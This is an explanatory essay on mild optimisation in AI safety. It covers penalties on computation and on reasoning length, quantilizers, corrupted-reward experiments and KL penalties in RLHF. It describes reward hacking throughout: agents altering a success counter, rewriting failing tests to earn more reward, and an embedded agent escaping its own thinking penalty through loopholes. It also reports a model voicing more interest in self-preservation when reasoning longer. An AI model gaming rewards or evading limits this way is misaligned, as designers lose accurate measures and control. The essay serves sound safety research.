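Penalising energy use gives the system a reason to stop. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent doubt that it has achieved its goal, and each check uses one unit of energy and halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.025 to its expected utility, the second 0.0125 and the third 0.00625. If the penalty is 0.01 per check, the system stops after the second, because the third would add less than the penalty.

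The bound still matters because it limits how much the penalty has to outweigh. If success is worth at most 1 point and each hour subtracts 0.01, no plan that takes more than 100 hours can score higher than doing nothing. With an unbounded goal, such as one point for every paperclip, a machine that makes one paperclip an hour adds 100 times as much as the penalty subtracts, so the system never has a reason to switch it off.

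### Thinking only as much as it pays

Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. Its basic rule is to keep computing as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the computation needed to achieve it, and then to act. Bounded optimality is a related standard for how well a program performs on a particular machine, given its limited speed and memory. By this standard, it is better for a program to find a good move in time than the perfect move too late.

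Kinniment, who cites *Principles of Metareasoning*, a paper co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as a foundation of this field, illustrates the rule with a slot machine. For a fixed price c, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes and then cash in the best one. Suppose her best ticket so far has the value m. The next one will beat it with probability 1 − m, and if it does, the average improvement will be half of the remaining distance to 1. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

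(1 − m)² / 2,

and she should stop once this is less than c, which means once m is above 1 − √(2c). With tickets at 0.02, she should stop at the first one above 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. With tickets at 0.0002, she should wait for one above 0.98, which takes about 50. If they cost more than 0.5, she should not buy any.

If a system is penalised for the computation it uses to think of each new plan, it will take the first plan above some threshold. It still maximises, but what it maximises is the plan's value minus the penalty for searching, so it searches mildly.

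The slot machine is a much simplified case, because the player knows how the numbers are distributed, every ticket costs the same and no ticket affects the next. In harder problems, one more step of thought may be worthless even though a hundred more would produce the answer, so a system that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and Kinniment mentions the danger of an infinite regress.

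The model also assumes that the number on the ticket is what the designers care about. Metareasoning determines how long to look for a high score but does not correct the score. A shorter search can still help. Suppose that honest plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that 9 in every 10,000 plans the system thinks of alter the counter and score 0.999. A system that accepts the first plan above 0.8 alters the counter about 0.4 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.98 this rises to about 4 per cent, and with a threshold of 0.998 to 31 per cent. Penalising computation protects the designers here because a system that settles for a lower score usually finds a good honest plan before it finds one that alters the counter. If altering the counter is the first plan the system thinks of, the protection disappears, because 0.999 passes all these thresholds and the penalty gives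 the system a reason to stop looking.

Kinniment's main idea is that a penalty on thinking might help to stop an agent from evading that same penalty. She considers embedded agents, whose thinking is a physical process in the world they act on, such as a program running on a chip. The objective of such an agent can refer to its own computation. She accepts that the penalty will have loopholes. For instance, the agent might hand its calculations to a computer that the penalty doesn't cover. But at the first step all its thinking is still penalised, so it takes the first action that seems good enough. If most such actions don't involve the loophole, the agent will probably miss it.

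The protection weakens over time. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of escaping the penalty at each step, the chance that it has escaped is 63 per cent after 100 steps and over 99 per cent after 500. Once it escapes completely, it goes back to maximising without restraint. A partial escape is also dangerous, because a smaller penalty on thinking leads the agent to search more, which makes the rest of the loophole easier to find. Kinniment warns that if a designer changes the penalty only slightly, this feedback could make the agent jump suddenly from mild behaviour to maximising.

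A well-measured penalty could also make an agent switch itself off, because once the penalty for further computation exceeds the benefit, the agent's best option is to use none. By the same reasoning, an agent facing hard puzzles or a high penalty might give up immediately. Kinniment's essay contains no experiments. She doubted that a straightforward version would produce stable mildness in real agents, though she was weakly to moderately positive about the general direction.

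### Reasoning models that pay for length

The closest large-scale test of penalising thinking comes from engineers who wanted to save money on reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computation to produce. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains that the usual training gives a correct answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. Since 2025, many researchers have added a penalty for length.

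Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

correct × (1 − α × f(length)),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function f compares the length of an answer with the model's other correct answers to the same question and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A hard question that needs 10,000 tokens therefore doesn't incur a larger charge than an easy one that needs 500. Because α is always below 1, a long correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

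They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, for only 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the larger model used about 30 per cent fewer tokens on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and lost about 1 per cent in accuracy. With α at 0.2, its chains of thought on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition, fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and it lost about 2 per cent in accuracy. The original model used more than a page to work out 1 + 1, and the trained one answered within a few tokens.

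Some of the reduction in tokens came from the extra training, because answers became shorter even with α at zero. Arora and Zanette also compared α at 0.2 with α at zero, which isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty reduced tokens by 77 per cent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, but by only 22 per cent on AIME. A mild optimiser should behave this way, saving most effort on easy problems and continuing to try on hard ones.

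Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length given in each question, such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." In their first version the reward is

correct − α × |requested length − actual length|,

with α at 0.0003. This produces precise control, with an average deviation of about 3 per cent on mathematics, but it isn't a resource penalty in the usual sense. A model that finds the answer in 300 tokens when the user has requested 3,600 loses 0.99 of its reward unless it keeps writing. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a limit. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns up to 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

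Aggarwal and Welleck found that the exact-length model scored about 1 per cent below the same model trained without length targets, with most of the loss on AIME. L1-Max closed the gap, often with far fewer tokens than the exact-length version. In both comparisons, the model without length targets was also limited to 4,000 tokens during training. The original model was allowed 24,000, and Aggarwal and Welleck predict, but have not shown, that L1 would match it after longer training. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes developers using the method at a larger scale, with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

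The simplest penalty produced the largest savings. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Earlier attempts to impose such a limit had reduced accuracy, which they blamed on the training procedure, not the limit. At the start, the model could learn nothing from nearly half of the questions because all 16 of its attempts at each earned zero, mostly for exceeding the limit. They left out these questions and those the model always got right, and made other changes that kept training stable.

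| Model | Tokens on MATH | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens on AIME | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, 7B | about 4,000 → 2,800 | about 1% lower | about 14,000 → 9,000 | about 2% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6 → 94.2 | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4 → 55.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, Nemotron 8B | 3,069 → 1,843 | 95.4 → 95.0 | 9,899 → 3,867 | 66.4 → 63.5 |

The Nemotron model, initially the strongest of the three, lost almost three points on AIME. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to public training data that were too easy for it. They recovered the lost points by merging the trained model with the original, and answers were still 46 per cent shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and small differences in either direction are weak evidence.

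Models can work much faster on mathematics with little or no loss of ability. This is progress on the 2016 requirement that making a system milder should not make it less capable, because earlier proposals came with no comparable measurements. The evidence covers fairly small models on questions whose answers a program can check.

The size of the penalty, α, is also hard to set. At 0.4, the highest value that Arora and Zanette tried, answers became shorter so quickly that accuracy dropped. Many training programs also divide the rewards for a group of answers by their spread, which can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. When every answer in the group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies even a tiny penalty to full strength. Arora and Zanette showed that the pressure to be brief is then the same for any α, and accuracy fell sharply when they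 included this step.

Other researchers have also encountered the danger of models using too little computation. In one of Liu and colleagues' less successful runs, easy questions came to dominate training, so the model settled at about 2,000 tokens although it could have used 4,000 without penalty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method, Light-R1, that limits the reward for brevity to prevent "length collapse" early in training. Penalising length only in correct answers can also make training more stable, though *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* described the reason as an open question.

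Several methods now vary the penalty with the difficulty of the question. One of those compared in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets the strength of the penalty for each question by how often the model gets it right. Liu and colleagues similarly halved the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions that their model could usually solve. The 7B model's answers became another 10 per cent shorter, but its AIME score fell from 55.6 to 53.9.

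### Does shorter reasoning improve behaviour?

If long reasoning led models into unwanted behaviour, penalising length might make them safer as well as using less computation. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant details.

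The effect varied with the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the fruit question, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every length. Gema and colleagues measured the effect of length in two ways, and the results did not always agree. In one set-up they told the model how much to think. In the other they had it answer five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The largest fall in accuracy, from 70 to 30 per cent for DeepSeek R1, appeared only in the second. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so that result doesn't show that the extra length caused the fall.

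Gema and colleagues also ran 15 tests of attitudes relevant to safety. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. The researchers conclude only that longer reasoning "may amplify" such tendencies. These tests record what a model says about itself, which can differ from what it does. The researchers also did not train any model with a length penalty, so the results do not show whether such training would reduce the tendency or only leave the model less room to express it.

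Making a system's answers shorter can also reduce how much it checks its work. When Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1's answers at 512 and 4,096 tokens, words associated with checking and correcting its own work were about half as frequent in the shorter answers. A mild optimiser can skip the thousandth check of a batch, but if it also skips the first, it may send out a faulty batch.

The mathematics experiments could not show whether penalising length leads to cheating, because they graded each final answer against a known solution and the models could not alter the scoring. But suppose an agent that repairs software can fix a fault in 3,000 tokens or rewrite the failing test in 200, and the program that assigns rewards judges the repair only by whether the tests pass. Without a length penalty, both methods earn the same reward, but with Arora and Zanette's formula, rewriting the test earns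 more. An efficiency table would count the 2,800 tokens saved as a success, so token savings are not evidence that a system's plans are safer.

A penalty on each answer also does not limit how hard a system searches overall. Liu and colleagues aim for more "intelligence per token", which is almost the opposite of penalising displayed intelligence, and they used the time saved to search more. Their 7B model can produce 256 answers to an AIME question in about 85 seconds, less time than the original model needs for one. At least one of the 256 was correct for 83 per cent of the questions. This is an excellent use of the time for someone with an answer key. But if a flawed proxy picks the winner from the 256 answers, the faster model puts far more optimisation pressure on that proxy than the original did with a single answer.

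## Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A designer who has 256 answers and a flawed score could limit the damage by drawing one at random from the 26 highest-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 paper, proposed a decision rule of this kind in 2015. An agent that follows it, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust to be safe on average. *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work, suggests a base of human actions, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. The agent then behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

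In the paperclip example, the base is the column of ordinary probabilities. The quantilizer first ranks the plans by measured success, which gives the order D, C, B, A, E. With q at 0.1, it keeps plans from the top of the list until their ordinary probabilities add up to 0.1. D contributes 0.0001, C 0.0009 and B 0.099, which total exactly 0.1, so A and E are excluded. It then picks one of the remaining plans at random, giving each a probability equal to its ordinary probability divided by q. This is 0.99 for B, 0.009 for C and 0.001 for D. If a plan's full probability would take the total past q, only the part needed to reach q counts.

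A maximiser with the same list always chooses D. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses a bad plan once in 100 orders, but someone with ordinary habits does so only once in 1,000. The next table shows the results for other values of q. Its last column assumes that measured success is accurate for A and B, and counts C and D as failures.

| q | A | B | C or D | E | Measured success | Chance of an honest batch |
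|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary behaviour) | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.669 | 0.668 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |

A quantilizer does badly if q is so large that it lets in mediocre plans, or so small that only cheating remains above the cut-off. When q drops from 0.1 to 0.01, measured success rises slightly but the chance of an honest batch falls by nine percentage points, so a designer who watched only the proxy would mistake this for a small improvement. If the proxy is bad enough, no value of q gives good results. For example, if workers could reach a high reading only by altering the counter, every selective quantilizer would favour altering it.

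### Why the cost grows by at most 1/q

Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer either drops a plan or divides its probability by q, so

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

for every plan. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

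A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as choosing actions at random from the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. In the paperclip example, if C and D each do 1 unit of harm and the other actions do none, the 0.1-quantilizer raises the average harm from 0.001 to 0.01, exactly the limit.

Designers can rely on this inequality without knowing what c is, listing the bad plans or being able to recognise one. Dividing the plans more finely could change the outcome under the penalty on surprising plans, but it makes no difference here, because the variants of B still add up to 0.099.

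Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a rule gave some plan a probability above p(a)/q, all the cost might lie on that plan, and the rule's expected cost would then be more than 1/q times that of the base. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every plan's probability at or below p(a)/q. To get the highest expected score within those limits, a rule must give the top-ranked plan as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A plan that never occurs in the base gets no probability, however high its score.

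The proof assumes that designers know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Designers who know more can do better. For instance, if they have good reason to think that the worst plans are concentrated at the very top of the ranking, they can skip the top thousandth and draw from the rest of the top tenth. In the example, this removes C and D, so the system always chooses B. But it would also discard any honest plan brilliant enough to rank that high.

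In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) reached the same rule from Goodhart's law. Here the score U is an estimate of the true value V, and the designers know only that over the base distribution the two differ by at most ε on average. The size of the error is itself a cost that is never negative, so

expected true value ≥ expected score − ε/q.

If the errors fall wherever they do most harm, a quantilizer with some value of q gives the best guarantee. If even that guarantee is below zero, the agent should do nothing instead. In the paperclip example, the average error is about 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from C and D. At q = 0.1 the guarantee is 0.990 − 0.010, or 0.980, the same as the actual chance of an honest batch.

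### What the base distribution has to supply

Doing 10 times as much harm as ordinary behaviour is acceptable only if ordinary behaviour does very little harm. If plan D does as much harm as losing 1,000 batches, ordinary behaviour loses a tenth of a batch per order through D on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses a whole batch, which is as much as it makes. If D were 10 times as harmful as that, even copying ordinary behaviour would do more harm than good, and no value of q could help.

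Good solutions must also be common enough in the base. If a worker notices the bent guide behind most defects once in 10,000 cases, a 0.1-quantilizer would straighten the guide about once in 1,000 orders. For a task that nobody can yet do, perhaps one ordinary plan in a trillion would work. A quantilizer would need a q of around one trillionth to have a fair chance of finding that plan, and its guarantee would then allow up to a trillion times the harm expected from ordinary plans. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of very capable systems along with the risks.

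A quantilizer also copies people's ordinary wastefulness. When it follows plan B, it works slowly as often as people following that plan do, unless speed is part of its score.

The choice of base determines which plans count as strange. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by causing more deaths from some other illness. A base of human behaviour makes this plan extremely rare, and also makes it rare to seize resources or hand the work to a maximiser. A uniform base offers no such protection, and the 0.1-quantilizer would choose D every time if it used one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules it analyses, so its results are much more relevant to quantilizers that draw equally from all possible actions than to those that draw from human ones.

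Language models learn to produce text much as people do, so they might provide the missing base, but users usually prompt them for a particular kind of text, which also selects from that base. Ryan Carey, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed this out in a short 2021 note that treats a prompted model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the guarantee is very weak, because it allows up to a billion times as much harm as ordinary human writing causes.

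### A maximiser with a few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser limited to short strategies. Suppose that strategies are computer programs, and that the base gives each n-bit program a probability of about 2^(−n), as if its bits were chosen by coin tosses. A quantilizer with q slightly below the probability of the best n-bit program then draws only programs that score at least as well as that one.

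A maximiser limited to about n bits of output can also match a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n). Suppose a random-number generator has drawn a long, fixed list of strategies from the base. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top fraction 2^(−n), so the maximiser can name one by giving its position in the list, which takes roughly n bits. Apart from a small constant, then, the two score equally well at any goal. A quantilizer corresponds to a maximiser with log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and about 20 at q = one in a million. On this view, anyone who doubts that restricting a powerful system's output makes it safe would have the same doubts about quantilizers.

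However, the equivalence is about scores, and the case for quantilizers is about limiting harm. Three bits are enough to choose one of eight plans. Any choice is fairly harmless if experienced factory workers proposed all eight, but one of the plans could be disastrous if they are arbitrary programs. The objection is therefore strong against a base that covers every possible program, and against a very small q, but weak against mild selection from a base of human actions. It does show that a small number of bits provides no safety by itself.

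### Many choices in a row

Most tasks involve more than one choice, and the guarantee can weaken quickly if the system quantilizes each choice separately. With two choices at q = 0.1, a pair of actions can be up to 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. With ten choices, the factor can reach 10^10. If the system instead draws once from the top tenth of complete ten-step plans, the factor is at most 10.

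Suppose a machine makes more paperclips without its safety guard, and the switch that disables the guard is protected by a keypad with a ten-digit code. Someone who presses ten digits at random has a one in 10 billion chance of opening the lock. If the system quantilizes each key press separately, and the correct digit always ranks highest, that digit is the entire top tenth. The system therefore presses the correct digit every time and opens the lock, though each press on its own is ordinary. If it instead ranks complete ten-digit sequences and draws once from the top tenth, its chance of opening the lock is at most one in a billion.

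Drawing each step separately is much less dangerous when the harms from different steps simply add up. If the system fills ten unrelated paperclip orders, quantilizing each at 0.1, the chance of at least one bad plan is about 9.6 per cent, which is less than ten times the 1 per cent for ordinary behaviour. The danger comes from steps that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, and designers can rarely rule these out in advance. MIRI also reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

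Drawing once over complete plans restores the guarantee but gives up much of the benefit. If a task has ten steps that each earn a random amount between 0 and 1, copying the base earns 0.5 per step on average, and drawing each step separately from the top tenth earns 0.95. A single draw from the top tenth of all ten-step plans earns only about 0.66 per step, because a plan can get into the top tenth by doing moderately well throughout. As a task gets longer, a quantilizer with a fixed q over whole plans gets closer to imitation. Ranking complete plans also requires a base distribution over them, and nobody has a record of how often people follow each possible course of action over a year.

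### When the score leaves out benefits

The guarantee covers costs, but a flawed score can also leave out benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out how this changes the result. It divides what the designers care about into an explicit reward, which the system knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. People demonstrate the task, and the paper assumes that their implicit reward is no worse than −k on average. They may forget to mention something, but they then have to get it right in the demonstrations. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how large the implicit reward can be.

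| What the explicit reward may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits only up to a limit | Quantilizer |
| Benefits of any size, harms only up to a limit | Maximiser or plain imitation, depending on the limit and on k |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Plain imitation |

The first case is close to Taylor's. If there are no hidden benefits, the guarantee is the quantilizer's expected explicit reward minus k/q. In the second case, a maximiser can lose only a limited amount, so the designers should either maximise and accept that loss or copy the demonstrations. Any option in between has a worse guarantee than one of these two.

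The third case is the most troubling, because people may look safe on average only because their good deeds cancel out the harm they do. Suppose that workers who follow plan A tend to chat with the maintenance crew, which prevents accidents and is worth 10 batches, while those who follow B overload a machine and do 50 batches' worth of damage. Neither effect appears in measured success. On average, ordinary behaviour gains 6 batches from A and loses about 5 from B, a small net gain. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses B almost every time and loses nearly 50. The theorem still holds, since 50 is about 10 times 5, but its bound depends on the total harm of ordinary behaviour, and the designers had seen only the net effect. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor found in quantilizers, which do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

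How much this matters depends on the task. A system that sorts parts in one factory has few ways to do great good by accident, so the first case may describe it fairly well. A system that runs a company or drafts laws falls under the third case.

### Tests on small systems

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They proved that no agent can do well in the worst case if any reward might be wrong in any way, so their positive results assume that only a limited number of states give false readings.

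Their quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. This amounts to a uniform base over states, with a cut-off in reward instead of a fixed fraction. When high rewards are plentiful and the agent can stay wherever it likes, its average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

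1 − (1 − √s)²,

where s is the share of states with false readings. If one state in 1,000 is false, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly everything.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the result in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The researchers compared the quantilising agent with two standard learning methods. Q-learning learns the value of each action by trial. In this test, it acted at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action that looked best. Softmax can choose any action but is more likely to choose those that look better. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time, and earned the following average true rewards.

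| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the false tile and spent almost all its time there, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilising agent usually did far better, but its results varied widely because it settled on a goal tile in some runs and on the false tile in others.

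With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the false one, so the agent should end up on each about half the time and average about 0.45. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 it earned much less, which is unlikely to be bad luck over 100 runs. With two and four goal tiles, the expected averages are 0.60 and 0.72, and the measured rewards are reasonably close. The experiment supports the general idea but is weak evidence about how to set the threshold.

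Whether random choice helps depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an honest state and many actions lead to a false one. An agent that randomises over actions, as softmax does, nearly always ends up in the false state, whereas one that randomises over states reaches each half the time. Choosing at random among the best complete policies can also fail, because many of them may collect their reward from the same false state. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent whose candidate policies must earn their rewards in separate sets of states, but they considered it impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

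They also speculated about a well-known boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Its score was only about 20 per cent higher than that of a winning strategy. An agent willing to accept a score about 20 per cent lower could therefore choose from many winning strategies.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks. He ranked recorded human attempts at each task by their proxy score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. For comparison, he trained another network to imitate all the attempts and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise the proxy.

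| Task | Recorded attempts | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay upright and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The maximising agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers got better true results than these agents each time.

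The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation, which is the harder comparison because a designer who wants only safety can copy people. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 performed substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers performed somewhat worse than the imitator. The best results came from Hopper, even though Carey's theorem gave a guarantee only in Pinball, where the missing part of the reward could never be positive.

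Carey notes two differences between the theorem and the test. The quantilizers learned from only a sample of human behaviour, and the trained networks only approximated the right distribution. The sample was small, since the top tenth of 380 pinball games is 38 games and the top hundredth is about four. A network that learns from so few examples may play worse because it has too little data, and this would hide any benefit from selecting better games.

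Both sets of tests were early and used small systems, and later tests of quantilizers themselves appear to be scarce. Recent work has concentrated on related methods such as best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this method as vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers.

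### Setting q and training the system

Taylor's theorems hold for any q, so designers still have to choose one. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed deriving q from how reliable the system's knowledge of its goal is. Generalisation bounds from learning theory limit how far a learned function's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training data. Such a bound on the value proxy would supply the ε in Taylor's inequality, and designers could then pick the q with the best guarantee.

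Under this formula, the best q is higher when the proxy is less reliable, which means milder optimisation. In the paperclip example, with an average error of 0.001, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.980. With an average error of 0.01, the best value is q = 0.7, which excludes only plan E and otherwise leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. The guarantee is then 0.941.

This improves on guessing, and it could make it harder to justify lowering q a little each time someone wants better results. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the bounds are. In the discussion of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a reader objected that classical learning theory predicts that neural networks will overfit in cases where they don't. If a bound greatly overstates the error, q would be close to 1 and the system would merely imitate people. The bound must also apply to the same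 base distribution from which the quantilizer draws. If the training data came from different factories, the measured error is a poor guide to the error in this factory.

*AISC team report* (2023), from a follow-up project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, examines what a system would have to know about its goal for maximising expected utility to be the wrong procedure. If its beliefs about the true goal are well calibrated, meaning that they are right as often as its confidence implies, it can discount suspicious scores in advance and then maximise safely. Quantilizing is therefore useful when designers cannot trust the system's uncertainty to be accurate but can trust the proxy's average error over ordinary cases. This requires less than knowing where the errors are, but the rare disasters that matter most contribute very little to an average measured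 on a limited sample.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for hard tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an overview page on a forum where much of this work first appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For a moderate q, designers can simply draw a few hundred plans from a model of the base, score them and pick one at random from the top fraction. With q at one in a million, the system would need to draw and score about a million plans to find one that qualifies. For still smaller values of q, designers would have to train a model to produce highly ranked plans directly, but ordinary training pushes it towards whatever scores best and does nothing to keep each plan's probability below p(a)/q. Replying to a reader of the essay "Risk-averse AIs" on the site of Forethought, a research organisation, one of its authors called how to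 train a quantilizer "an open problem".

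## Penalties for departing from a reference model

Quantilizers are hard to train, but developers have a standard way to keep a model near a trusted one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a model that has learned to predict text, fit a reward model to people's judgements of its answers, and then train the model to earn high rewards. The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the reference. The system maximises

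expected reward − β × KL(P ‖ p),

where P is the system's distribution over plans, p is the reference model's, and

KL(P ‖ p) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / p(a)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. β is the inverse of λ in Marklund and colleagues' formula, so a high β makes the system milder.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the optimum, the system cannot gain by moving a little probability from one plan to another, so R(a) − β × ln(P(a)/p(a)) must be equal for all plans, where R(a) is the reward for plan a. Rearranging gives

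P(a) = p(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system keeps the reference model's habits but multiplies each plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

For the paperclip plans, with ordinary behaviour as the reference, the results are as follows.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.197 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
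| β = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.1, altered counter reports 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.999999 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the system behaves almost exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.5. As β falls, it moves from A to B and then to C and D.

The last row shows how the two methods differ when the score can exceed 1. Measured success has so far been a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but many reward models have no upper limit. If the altered counter reports 3, C's factor becomes exp(30), about 10 trillion, and the penalised system chooses C in all but about one in a million orders. Always choosing C raises the reward by about 2 and incurs a penalty of only 0.70. A 0.1-quantilizer still chooses C 0.9 per cent of the time, because it uses the score only to rank the plans.

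### A price on deliberation

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the same formula as a theory of how an agent with limited resources decides. The agent starts with habits p and uses resources to turn them into a final choice P. They assume that the amount needed to settle on an event depends only on the event's probability, adds up over successive steps, and is larger for less likely events. The only formula that fits these assumptions is a constant times minus the logarithm of the probability. They compare this amount to the work a piston does in pushing a gas molecule into one part of its box. That work follows the same formula, with the part's share of the box's volume in place of the probability.

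The KL divergence of an agent's policy from the reference model is the average surprisal of its plans minus the policy's entropy, where a plan's surprisal is the negative log of its probability under the reference model. An agent that settles on a single plan has zero entropy, so its divergence is just that plan's surprisal. Because entropy lowers the divergence, the penalty gives the agent a reason to spread probability over several plans.

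Ortega and Braun connect this penalty to search by describing an agent that draws several numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest. The urn works much like Kinniment's slot machine, and they show that the number of draws plays the same role as 1/β. The agent avoids the infinite regress that Kinniment mentioned because it draws until its resources run out and doesn't have to work out how long to think.

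The KL penalty therefore penalises deliberation, provided that the agent finds plans by drawing them from its habits. But an agent that already knows how to alter the counter gets the same 7-nat penalty for plan C while hardly deliberating.

### When errors have heavy tails

In experiments first published in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance fell once the KL divergence grew too large, which suggested that a tight limit might be enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that for some kinds of error, no limit above zero is tight enough. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average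 reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

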